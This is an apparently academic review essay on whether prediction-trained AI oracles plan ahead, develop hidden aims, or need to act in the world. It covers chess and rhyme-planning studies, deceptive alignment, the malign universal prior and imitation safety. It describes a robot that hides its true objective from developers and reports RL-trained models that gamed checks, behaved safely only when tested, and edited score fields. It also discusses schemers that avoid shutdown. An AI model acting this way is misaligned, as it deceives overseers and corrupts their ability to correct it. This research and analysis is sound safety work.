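Chess is convenient for testing whether trained networks plan, because computers can establish the best line of play. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The full engine searches through many continuations, but the study used only the network, which takes a single position and gives each legal move a probability. This network was trained on the results of an earlier model's searches, so its training was offline and its task was to predict a planner.

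To find positions that require calculation, Jenner and colleagues took 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, removed those that a weaker network could solve, and kept those that Leela solved, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

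They first trained a probe, a small classifier that reads some fact from a network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output). The probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy before anyone had played the first. Probes on a copy of the network with random weights reached only 15%, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

A network can contain information without using it, so the researchers use activation patching to test whether it does. They run the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board with a different best move. They then rerun the original puzzle, replacing the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered board. If the output changes a lot, the network was using the replaced information.

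At the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues expected large effects from the altered square and from the landing square of the first move. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

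They also found an attention head that often carries information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. An attention head is a part of the network that passes information between positions, which here are squares of the board. When they ablated this one connection (set it to zero), out of about 1.5 million between squares, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50% to 18%.

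A network that learned to predict the results of a search had therefore learned some look-ahead of its own, as the argument about planners would suggest. But Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play in each puzzle. Internal search also requires comparing alternatives, which they did not test for.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) selected 609 puzzles that had two roughly equally good lines of play and in which the network gave each line a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This is the expected result if the network takes later consequences into account when choosing between the two.

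Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the probe for the seventh was weak. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, especially when checkmate was near. Other heads mattered more in other types of position. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The difference matters for an oracle because a general ability to plan might carry over to questions about people, while a large stock of chess patterns would not.

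Whatever the mechanism, the information in these experiments is about pieces and squares. Nothing in the results suggests that the network represents the opponent's nervousness or the computer it runs on. Like a classifier that rates chess moves, the network plays chess only when something else makes the moves it rates highest.

### Coming words in language models

Planning and prediction are harder to separate in a system that writes. Someone drafting a blog post might ask whether to write for experts or beginners. The answer depends on whether the post will include a certain technical idea, which the writer hasn't decided yet. The writer predicts that decision to choose an audience, and later makes the decision itself. A language model that produces text one token at a time is in a similar position, since the best next token can depend on what it will write later.

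Internal planning is visible when a model writes rhymes. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) starts from an example that Lindsey and colleagues studied in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activations at the end of the first line already represented "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those activations, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

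Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations while it runs. To steer from one rhyme to another, they averaged the activations at the end of many lines that rhyme with "pain" and did the same for lines that rhyme with "sick". They then added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages at a single position in the first line of a new couplet.

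In most of the models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model's second lines normally rhyme. The words before the rhyme also changed. One model had continued a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To check whether the earlier words in the second line prepare for the rhyme, researchers deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked each model to fill in the missing word. Without the first line, the models had no sign that the word needed to rhyme. Every model still supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have been leading towards it.

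Similar behaviour appeared in answers to questions. The model has to write "a" if the answer is "heart" and "an" if it is "eye". In all 23 models, steering at the end of the question towards a noun that begins with a consonant made "a" more common and "an" less common, before the noun had appeared.

Some of this evidence may have a simpler explanation. In most of the models, steering worked well only on the last word of the first line. Changing the activations there may have the same effect as replacing that word in the input, and a model given "light" instead of "wing" will rhyme with "light" whether or not it plans ahead. The test with the deleted first line is better evidence because it is based on the words the model wrote.

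In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard with two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the future word fit. They don't treat successful probing as enough to show planning. A model that recites 0, 2, 4, 6 isn't planning, although a probe could probably predict many of the later numbers.

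Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct next word is "an" because "accountant" comes after it. The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's internal activity as features, each ideally standing for one concept. Features for "accountant" were active before the model had written the article. Setting such features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in sentences where the models had failed, including in the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. The choice of article therefore depended partly on a noun the model had not yet written.

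The same models planned much less when they completed couplets. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for a new one. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%, which is evidence of forward planning. But the models hardly adapted the words in between to the new rhyme. While Hanna and Ameisen kept steering a model towards that rhyme, it was as likely to produce it after its original words as after the words it had written under steering.

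Tracing the features showed why. The models begin the second line with little planning, and near its end they retrieve the rhyming sound from the end of the first line. Larger models occasionally plan a short phrase such as "in the night", but rarely a whole line.

Maar and colleagues found backward planning in every model, including the Qwen-3 family, where Hanna and Ameisen found hardly any in couplets. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line is biased towards its rhyme more than chance would explain. Hanna and Ameisen instead compared two sets of words while steering was already pushing the model towards the rhyme, which could hide a slight bias. The most likely explanation is that these models prepare for their rhymes, but only weakly.

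Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* that finding a future word inside a model can be misleading. They studied the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 model families in sizes up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well, although it was on average eight tokens away (a token is a word or part of a word). In ordinary prose, a probe for the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from how common each token is.

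They then patched the line break with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in 63% of samples at the most effective layer, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched. Those two models depended on the last word of the first line throughout, so the information at the line break was present but had little effect on the rhyme. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each, and the 95% confidence interval for the 63% runs from 48% to 78%. The gap between Gemma-3-27B and the others is still far too large to be due to chance. Maar and colleagues had also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma2 9B.

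Similarly, if a probe showed that an oracle represents how readers will react to its answer, that would not establish that the oracle chooses the answer to produce that reaction.

### From coming words to events in the world

These studies show that a system trained only to predict can plan. They also weaken the claim that such planning makes a predictor an agent, because every plan they found concerns a chess position or the model's own next words. A model that chooses "an" because "accountant" comes next is fitting one part of its output to another. To optimize the world, it would have to choose a word because of what readers will do after they see it. Most of the language results also don't demonstrate internal search, because they show that a model represents one future word or sound in advance but don't show that it compared several candidates. The chess puzzles with two good lines come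 closest to showing such a comparison.

The bank example suggests a possible test for world-directed optimization. Suppose researchers could change an oracle's internal estimate of how strongly depositors react, from weakly to strongly, while keeping the fixed point at 60%. An honest oracle would print 60% both times. If the oracle instead chose its forecast to improve its score, the forecast would move from about 63% to 100%. None of the five studies included such a test, and writing a couplet or solving a chess puzzle gives a network no incentive to influence anyone.

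The lack of such behaviour in these models is weak evidence about stronger ones, partly because new mechanisms can appear abruptly as models get larger. When Ma and Rui patched the line break in the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 models, the rhyme never changed. It changed most of the time in the 27-billion-parameter model, so testing only the two smaller models would have suggested that the family lacked this mechanism.

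Researchers can also miss a mechanism that is present if they test too few of its parts at once. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui first patched attention heads at the line break one at a time and saw no measurable effect. Patching the three heads that attended most strongly to the rhyme word also did almost nothing. When they patched five heads, the model switched rhymes in 46% of samples, and in 57% in a stricter test that isolated the path from the rhyme word.

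The researchers also knew what they were looking for, since anyone can tell which word should rhyme. A hidden aim might never depend on a single word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that researchers would have to start from broader behaviour, such as a model refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, and trace its causes. They note that little work has done this, and that few of the tools needed exist for large open models.

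How a model is trained may matter as much for planning as its size. When a model learns from existing text, it is given the correct preceding words at every step, so even if it fails to prepare for "accountant", it is still given "an" before it has to predict the noun. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this reduces the pressure to plan, and that models may face more pressure when they have to continue from their own mistakes, as in reinforcement learning on their own outputs. Maar and colleagues did not test that explanation, but in their comparison, the versions of each model that were further trained to follow instructions generally showed more planning than the versions that were not.

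## Whether training for accuracy produces a system with aims of its own

A network that has learned to plan does not yet have an aim. An oracle's developers never write one into it; they only choose how to score its answers. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) explain in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* how training could still produce a model with an aim that nobody chose.

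Training searches through possible networks for one that does well on the developers' score. The network it finds may not do any searching itself. An image classifier usually doesn't, just as a bottle cap doesn't, even though a person searched through possible designs for one that would keep water in the bottle. But training can also find a network that runs its own search, comparing possible outputs or plans by an objective stored inside it. Such a network is called a learned optimizer, and its own objective determines what it does after training.

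A network that learned the flood simulator's method would also count as a learned optimizer. The danger arises only if the network could advance its objective by changing the world.

### Why training might favour a search

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a search becomes more useful as the questions become more varied. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose training has P bits to spend and the system must handle N kinds of question that have nothing in common. Training can spend its bits on rules for each kind of question, or it can spend f(x) of them on building a search that adds x bits of its own to every question. Each kind of question then receives

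(P − f(x))/N + x.

They assume that training settles on the x that makes this total largest. Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 100 bits of training, so that training can produce at most 10 bits of search. With 10 kinds of question, putting all the training into rules gives each kind 100 bits, while putting it all into search gives each kind only 10. With 1,000 kinds, rules give each kind one bit and search still gives 10. In this example, search is the better use of training once there are more than 100 kinds of question. A flood formula for one valley handles far fewer kinds than that, but an oracle that has to answer anything probably handles more.

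The paper calls this a toy model. The model's weakest assumption is that a search is about as hard to build for varied questions as for similar ones. A search has to list the options, predict what each would lead to and judge the results, and each step may get harder as the questions become more varied. One reader expected that a large enough set of learned rules could play chess well without any search.

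Training may also lead a network to search because it tends to favour simple networks. A general method for solving mazes is shorter than a list of every turn through one long maze, so training on a single maze might produce a network that can solve any maze. A penalty on slow computation makes search less likely, because following a rule is quicker than searching. Developers can also reduce the network's need to learn search by programming the search themselves, as they did for the flood simulator.

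Training may not find a search algorithm even if one would improve the score. Gradient descent makes small changes that each reduce the error, and a partly formed search algorithm may not reduce it at all. Hubinger and colleagues therefore leave open the question of how often ordinary training would produce a learned optimizer.

### How its objective could differ from accuracy

Developers select a network by its outputs, so they can't distinguish objectives that produce the same outputs on the training data. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes where all the doors happen to be red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things score equally well until someone puts them in a maze with blue doors.

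The same ambiguity arises when a forecaster learns from gauge records. Its objective might be to predict the river's level or the gauge's reading, which agree as long as nobody tampers with the gauge. It might also be to minimize error on the current question or total error on all the questions it will ever receive. On a fixed dataset, these last two objectives lead to identical forecasts because no answer affects a later question. After release, only a forecaster that minimizes total error has a reason to avoid being switched off.

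A network may even do better in training by pursuing a substitute for the developers' objective. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people mostly care about things like food, company and avoiding pain. A child who dislikes pain will try not to stub a toe, without having to work out that the injury would slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

Accuracy has an advantage over more ambitious goals because it is simpler to describe. Each additional bit in an objective's description roughly doubles the number of shorter alternatives, so ruling them all out with well-chosen training examples becomes exponentially harder as the description gets longer. "Give low-error forecasts" is much shorter than a description of everything people value, though adding "without interfering" makes it longer.

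Hubinger and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training to keep an objective its developers didn't intend. In their example, developers run a robot five times and can modify it only after the first or second run. They want it to go to corner A, but its objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, they leave it alone, and it can reach B three times.

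Such deception requires an objective that extends beyond the next weight update. The system must also know that training selects it by some standard and expect that selection to end. A predictor could learn about its training from its data. For example, a model that forecasts technology shares might read about current AI and recognize its own situation. It is less clear why a predictor would acquire an objective that lasts across updates. The paper's most plausible case is an environment where actions in one round permanently affect later rounds, but a fixed dataset contains no such effects.

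### Agents inside simple hypotheses

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a different way for a predictor to contain aims, in which the aims belong to beings inside one of its hypotheses.

The argument concerns an ideal predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data. It gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each additional bit of length, and discards programs that conflict with the data. Researchers call this weighting the universal prior or the Solomonoff prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* summarizes the worry that many of these programs will contain agents with preferences who will try to influence the predictions.

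Very short programs can generate rich worlds. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few rules. If such a program runs long enough, intelligent life might appear in it. In the comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano told the story from the point of view of a civilization in such a world.

1. Its scientists discover that their physics is a very short program, and suspect that someone outside is running such programs to make predictions.
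2. They care about what happens in the outside world, so they work out what data an outside predictor making an important decision would be trying to match.
3. They reproduce that data in places where the program's output might be read. They might arrange clumps of matter the size of stars, for example, or build a quadrillion cameras.
4. If they match all the data so far, the predictor trusts their program. They can then insert a false prediction at the moment when it matters most.

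The argument depends on which program is shorter. If the data come from a camera on Earth, the straightforward program has to specify the laws of physics and then locate that camera at an arbitrary spot in a vast universe. The other program also has to specify physics and a place to read from, but the inhabitants of the universe it describes are trying to be read. Christiano thinks far more reading rules would pick up their signals than would pick up a camera whose builders weren't trying to be read. Even if the civilization has only a 1% chance of attempting this, accounting for that adds only about 7 bits to the program's length.

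Michael Cohen, who wrote the post, objected that the inhabitants can't see their program's output. He argued that no experiment in their world could reveal which part of that world the program reads, and that intelligence doesn't help anyone guess without evidence. Christiano replied that they don't need to know, because they can ignore the reading rules they have no hope of influencing and target many of the others at once.

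Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, propose a shorter program than the one containing the civilization. If the civilization picks its data from worlds where predictions matter, a program could pick from those worlds directly. It would gain the same advantage without any inhabitants who might later lie. Cohen and Hutter add that if the program with the civilization were simpler, we should believe that something similar is producing our own experiences. They also note that Christiano considers the argument only possibly correct for the AI systems people will actually build.

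No computer can run the ideal predictor, and a real network can't simulate a universe for billions of years. People discussing *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* disagreed about whether using such a prior could take much more computing power than understanding it well enough to manipulate it. One commenter thought it could, because algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency.

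The argument matters more for the ideal posterior that Bengio and colleagues want their Predictor to approach, which weights its hypotheses in a similar way. They measure danger by what this posterior predicts, so their bound on the chance of a dangerous Predictor gives no protection if agents inside the hypotheses have corrupted the posterior. Such corruption seems unlikely, given how many things the civilization would have to get right.

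### What the gradient passes through

Langosco expected the network itself to use any new ability to improve its accuracy. A critic replied by examining what gradient descent calculates.

L(m, d) is the average error of model m in the world that results from deploying model d. Ordinary training adjusts m on fixed data. It doesn't calculate how changing the model would change the world, so no gradient passes through d. If part of a predictor began to distort today's forecasts to make next year's events easier to predict, today's forecasts would get worse and the gradient would weaken that part. This would happen even if next year's benefit outweighed the loss, because the gradient doesn't account for that benefit.

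The critic thought that if developers keep retraining a deployed predictor on new data, they select for a small value of

L(m, m) − min L(k, m),

where the minimum is over all models k. This is the gap between the model's error and the lowest error that any model could have had in the world that m brought about. In the bank example, printing 100% had an expected score of 0.20, but a forecast of 80% would have scored 0.16 in the resulting world, so the gap is 0.04. At the honest forecast of 60%, the gap is zero.

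Langosco pointed out that a model could also close the gap by making the world so random that no model could predict it. The critic doubted that training would settle on this strategy. A model that had made the world almost unpredictable could still reduce its error slightly by learning whatever pattern remained, and the gradient would push it to do that, but not to add more randomness.

Langosco also replied that the original argument had assumed offline training. While a predictor is weak, it can't do better than predict honestly. Once it is clever enough to understand its situation, it can keep making the same predictions as a harmless model until training ends, and then behave differently. The two models have the same error throughout training, so nothing obvious in training favors the harmless one.

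The critic answered that the same is true of a predictor that works perfectly in training and then crashes, or displays a picture of a paperclip, and nobody expects training to produce those. Gradient descent also produces less competent versions of a network first, so a schemer that sometimes mistakes training for deployment should appear before one that always recognizes training. When the earlier schemer made that mistake, it would issue a forecast meant to influence somebody and lose accuracy. The resulting correction might teach it to recognize training better, but the critic thought it would be easier for the network to stop scheming than to learn when to scheme.

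The comparison with a crashing program is a little unfair to Langosco. Training does not reward whatever makes a program crash, but it does reward a general ability to work out what would improve a forecast, and Langosco claims that the dangerous behaviour develops from that ability. The point about incompetent predecessors is stronger, but it assumes that the tendency to influence people affects the forecasts while the predictor is still bad at it. If that tendency first appears after release, training has no mistake to correct.

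Langosco has to assume that the predictor already aims to be accurate by any available means before that aim has affected any forecast, while the critic has to assume only that the predictor learned good habits for directing its computation.

### Whether a hidden aim would survive

Cohen and Hutter give a reason to prefer the description in terms of habits, even if part of the predictor does pursue accuracy as a goal. Suppose this part chooses what the predictor attends to. To choose well, it needs a model of what its choices do. In a simple model, a choice changes the rest of the computation and therefore the forecast. In a more complicated model, a choice also changes the memory of a machine on Earth, and could affect people through it.

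Both models fit everything the part has experienced, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no outside effects until it produces an output. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect the part to use the simple model. The part may know a lot about the Earth and its computers without connecting its own options to any of it. It could discover the connection only by affecting the outside world for the first time, and it has no reason to try.

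That is a good answer to Langosco when a predictor runs as a sealed calculation. It is weaker for a forecaster that chooses its own web searches, like the one Afifi and colleagues trained, because its choices regularly bring back pages from other computers. A model that covers only the calculation no longer fits the data the system receives.

Cohen and Hutter also doubt that a deceptive part of the network could protect itself during training. Some part of the network has to compute the correct prediction, and the deceptive part only has to approve it, which they remark a rock could do. The weights that store the deceptive part's aim don't improve accuracy, so gradient descent should gradually repurpose them to do so. The deceptive part can't prevent this, because it can only approve the prediction or spoil it, which gives it almost no control over how a huge number of weights will change.

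They acknowledge that this argument isn't conclusive. It is clearest when the weights used for predicting are separate from those used for scheming. If the same planning machinery is used for both, removing the aim might make the predictions worse. They also complain that people apply the deceptive-alignment argument to predictors although its examples come from reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues say they focus largely on reinforcement learning, and they claim only that deception could happen.

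### The case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter mainly study a system that predicts what a human would do and then does it. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. A system that did either would be imitating people very poorly, so the better it has learned to imitate them, the less likely it is to do either.

David Krueger objects that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is often a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler rule and pursue goals far more ruthlessly than anyone in its data. Cohen and Hutter answer that the data would contradict that rule, because even people who spend hours on the wording of a paper don't first take over the world to make sure they get it right.

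Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator that treats its own recent text as the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continues the story to its usual ending, in which the AI conquers the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author can write that a character conquers the world but can't write a plan that would work. They argue that a good imitation of the author would have the same limitation.

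One reader objected that nobody has ever had the power to dominate everyone else, so the data can't show what a person would do with it. The reader still thought imitation was probably safe, because it seemed unlikely to give an AI such power.

The main drawback of imitation for anyone who wants an oracle is that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it imitates, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out. The paper suggests asking a predictive model about people who don't exist yet, such as more capable researchers in a possible future, but even that can't exceed what some conceivable human could do. An imitation of a hydrologist would repeat the hydrologist's mistakes. An oracle trained on measurements of the river can do better, but its target is then no longer human behaviour, so Cohen and Hutter's simple argument no longer applies,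 although their arguments about attention and gradients still do.

Developers train language models to imitate human text, then train them with rewards while penalizing them for moving too far from the original model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can fail to prevent bad behaviour when the original model is a Bayesian predictor. An oracle that starts as a harmless imitator may therefore become harmful once it is trained with rewards.

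### Experiments with rewarded models

In an early comparison, *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that training on human preferences makes models less accurate at predicting the next token in arbitrary documents. They suggest that a model keeps a long answer coherent by following an implicit blueprint, a set of phrases that recur whenever it answers the same prompt. The blueprint would help the model write, but make it poor at predicting documents that lack those phrases.

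Li and colleagues thought this trade-off between acting and predicting might be fundamental. Later results suggest the trade-off depends on the reward. When Turtel and colleagues rewarded a model for accurate probabilities about past events, its forecasts improved. But forecasting events differs from predicting arbitrary text, so a model might get better at one and worse at the other.

Alparslan and colleagues found that worrying reasoning rose and then fell across 16 points in the training of OLMo-3-7B-Think. They tested the model after training on example answers, again after training on preferred and rejected answers, at 13 points while it was being rewarded for correct work, and at the end. In one scenario, an AI organizing a climate conference learns that influential sceptics plan to attend and is asked what it would do, including any steps that people might not notice.

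| Stage of training | Responses flagged | Rate | 95% interval | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 19 of 76 | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 75.0% |
| After preference training | 29 of 76 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 64.5% |
| Rewards for correctness, step 200 | 35 of 76 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 55.3% |
| Rewards for correctness, step 800 | 17 of 76 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% | 77.6% |
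| Final model | 9 of 76 | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 88.2% |

Ten of the 16 additional flagged responses at the peak had already appeared before the rewards for correctness began. The peak may be partly noise, since the rate was 34.2% at step 175 and 38.2% at step 275. The labels are also least reliable at the peak, where the two judge models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed on only 55.3% of the responses, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

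The fall from the first stage to the final model is better supported. Thirteen responses that the main judge had flagged at first were no longer flagged at the end, and only three changed in the other direction. The paper's abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 for two tests of this fall, while the body gives 0.009 and 0.02. All four are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion, but it makes the exact figures less reliable. A 32-billion-parameter version of the model also showed a fall, from 35.5% to 22.4%, although the researchers tested it only at the first stage and the end.

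These scores describe what the model wrote, so a lower rate could mean that it reasons less often about deceiving people or avoiding shutdown, or that it still does so but writes it down less often. The researchers also limited each response to 1,024 tokens. If the model learned to think at greater length, the limit may have cut off more of its answers late in training before it described any plan.

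The results still fit the critic's position better than the simple expectation that more reward produces more power-seeking. Acquiring computers or avoiding shutdown can't make a wrong solution to an equation correct, so this training offered little reward for either.

Training can have a different effect when there is another way to score well. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) describes four training environments, each built with a loophole. Models trained in them often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. They behaved safely only in situations that looked like tests, claimed too much confidence in their own answers, copied text to raise an automatic score, or changed a score field that had been left accessible to them.

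Changing the score field resembles taking over the camera in Langosco's example, because the reward rises without the answer improving. In some cases the models' ordinary performance stayed the same or improved, so developers who checked only that would have missed the problem. The tricks carried over to other tasks to a limited extent, and other models learned them by training on the first model's outputs. In several cases, tricks learned through rewards were harder to remove than copied ones.

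None of this establishes that the models had an objective of their own in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, since reinforcement can strengthen a trick without producing an internal search for ways to meet an objective. But an oracle wouldn't need such an objective to become unreliable or interfere with its own scoring. Developers can grade flood forecasts against measured river levels and proofs with a proof checker. For questions that nobody knows how to check, they would have to rely on human raters, other models or the oracle's own assessment, and training could reward the oracle for exploiting weaknesses in any of these.

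## Whether the hardest questions can be answered without acting

Even if developers could grade every answer perfectly, an oracle might be unable to answer some questions until someone collects the evidence that would settle them. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that a system that can collect this evidence itself will answer questions better than one that can only answer.

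### Why an agent might answer better

Part of Branwen's argument is economic. If a person's approval takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, improving the program can at most double its speed. People can also become weaker than the programs they work with. In "advanced chess", where players consult chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. AI companies are also trying to build agents because their users want them, according to *Aren’t AIs just tools?* on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on AI risk.

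These are reasons to expect companies to build agents, but they don't show that an agent would answer questions better than an oracle. Branwen's other argument is that an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, so it does at least as well as an oracle, and better where acting would help. Branwen adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless and must look far enough ahead to benefit from its exploration.

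A system that chooses its own data can need far less of it. Suppose engineers want to know how far they can open a sluice before a meadow floods, to within a thousandth of the sluice's full range. If they get results for settings picked at random, they need roughly 2,000 results. If they choose the settings, they can start in the middle, see whether the meadow floods, and keep testing the middle of the range that remains. Ten trials are enough, because ten halvings leave 1/1,024 of the range.

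Branwen finds useful choices like this at every level of an AI system. A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to compute. During training, it can choose which examples to study next. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that never appeared in the human games. At the outermost level, a system can run experiments in the physical world.

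Most of these choices affect only what happens inside the computer. If the engineers' archive already holds a result for every sluice setting, an oracle can find the answer by opening ten files. If nobody has run the tests, someone has to move a real sluice ten times and may flood the meadow. Branwen sees no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only layers that a system can model and control. But which layer the system controls matters a great deal for safety, and the benefits of letting it choose files are not evidence that it needs to control the sluice.

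The argument that an agent can always choose to do nothing also depends on what "better" means. If it means a better Brier score for Friday's forecast, the dam controller can outscore any meteorologist by making the forecast come true, but that doesn't help a town that wants to know what the river will do. When the system should not influence the event, acting can help only by producing evidence.

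### Two explanations for the same floods

Some gaps in the evidence remain however many records an oracle reads. Branwen points out that experts avoid the worst mistakes, so data from their routine work contain little about what happens when someone makes one. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a critique of the passive design, goes further and argues that no system can work out the correct causal model without causal assumptions or actions.

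Suppose a town's records show that an old sluice upstream was open in half of all weeks. The river flooded in 80% of those weeks and in 20% of the weeks when the sluice was shut. One explanation is that opening the sluice causes floods. Another is that the sluice has no effect, and the keeper opens it whenever heavy rain arrives. In that case, heavy rain falls in half of all weeks and causes a flood 80% of the time, compared with 20% in drier weeks.

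Both explanations give the same probability to every possible set of records, so a thousand years of records wouldn't change the odds between them. Adding rainfall records wouldn't help, because the keeper never leaves the sluice shut in heavy rain.

An ordinary forecast doesn't require choosing between the two explanations. If the keeper has just opened the sluice, the chance of a flood is 80% under both. But they imply different outcomes if the keeper didn't control the sluice, for example if a coin toss decided each week whether to open it.

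| Situation | Chance of a flood if the sluice causes floods | Chance of a flood if rain causes floods |
|---|---|---|
| The keeper opens the sluice | 80% | 80% |
| The keeper leaves it shut | 20% | 20% |
| A coin toss opens it | 80% | 50% |
| A coin toss shuts it | 20% | 50% |
| The town shuts it for good | 20% | 50% |

The coin breaks the link between the sluice and the rain. If the sluice causes floods, then in 80% of weeks the river will flood with the sluice open or stay within its banks with the sluice shut. If rain causes them, this match will occur in only 50% of weeks. Each matching week therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the sluice explanation by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each other week multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If 16 weeks out of 20 match, the odds shift by

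1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴ ≈ 47.

Two explanations that started out equally likely now stand at about 47 to 1.

An honest oracle could still answer without the experiment. If it gave the two explanations equal weight, it would put the chance of a flood with the sluice permanently shut at 35%, the average of 20% and 50%. That number correctly expresses its uncertainty, but the town would much rather know which explanation is true.

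One commenter on the critique argued that causal assumptions are easy to find, because causes generally come before their effects and people are usually right when they describe one thing as causing another. The critic replied that a system relying on such assumptions would be a "knowledge indexing AI" and not a scientist.

Timing can't show whether the rain or the open sluice causes the flood, because both come before it, but other knowledge might. If engineers can calculate that the open sluice raises the river by only two centimetres, it is probably not the cause. Or the sluice may once have jammed shut during heavy rain. A flood that week would be four times as likely if rain causes floods as if the sluice does, so a single old newspaper report of one could quadruple the odds in favour of rain.

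Another objection in the critique is that Bengio and colleagues train their Predictor on mere associations. But the training records can include experiments and accidents, and a report of a randomized trial contains the same causal information whether or not the reader ran the trial. The causal argument therefore establishes that somebody has to intervene, or have intervened already, but not that the oracle has to.

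### What different questions require

Questions differ in what an oracle would need in order to answer them, as the river again illustrates.

| Requirement | Example | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | How fast will water flow through a channel of this shape? | A computer works through known equations |
| Reading | Has the sluice ever jammed in heavy rain? | Someone or something searches existing records |
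| New measurement | How deep is the river tonight? | Someone or something reads an instrument |
| Intervention | Would shutting the sluice prevent floods? | Someone or something moves the sluice and watches the river |

What it takes to answer a question can change. After the town publishes the results of a coin-toss trial, anyone can answer the sluice question by reading them. An oracle with a good enough physical model of the valley could answer it by reasoning.

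Where a question does need a new measurement or an intervention, the oracle can recommend one to people, as Karnofsky's tool would. In the arrangement that Branwen criticizes, an AI predicts which chemicals will work as drugs and doctors run the trials. How much this slows the work depends on how long the experiment takes. If the council takes a day to approve a 20-week sluice trial, the work takes less than 1% longer. But if a person takes ten seconds to approve a one-second software test, removing the person makes the work 11 times as fast. The pressure to let the system act for itself is therefore strongest where experiments are quick and each depends on the result of the last.

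### How far thought can go

A question can be extremely hard without requiring any action in the world. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) notes that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. It also tested agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right at an average cost of $2.33. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

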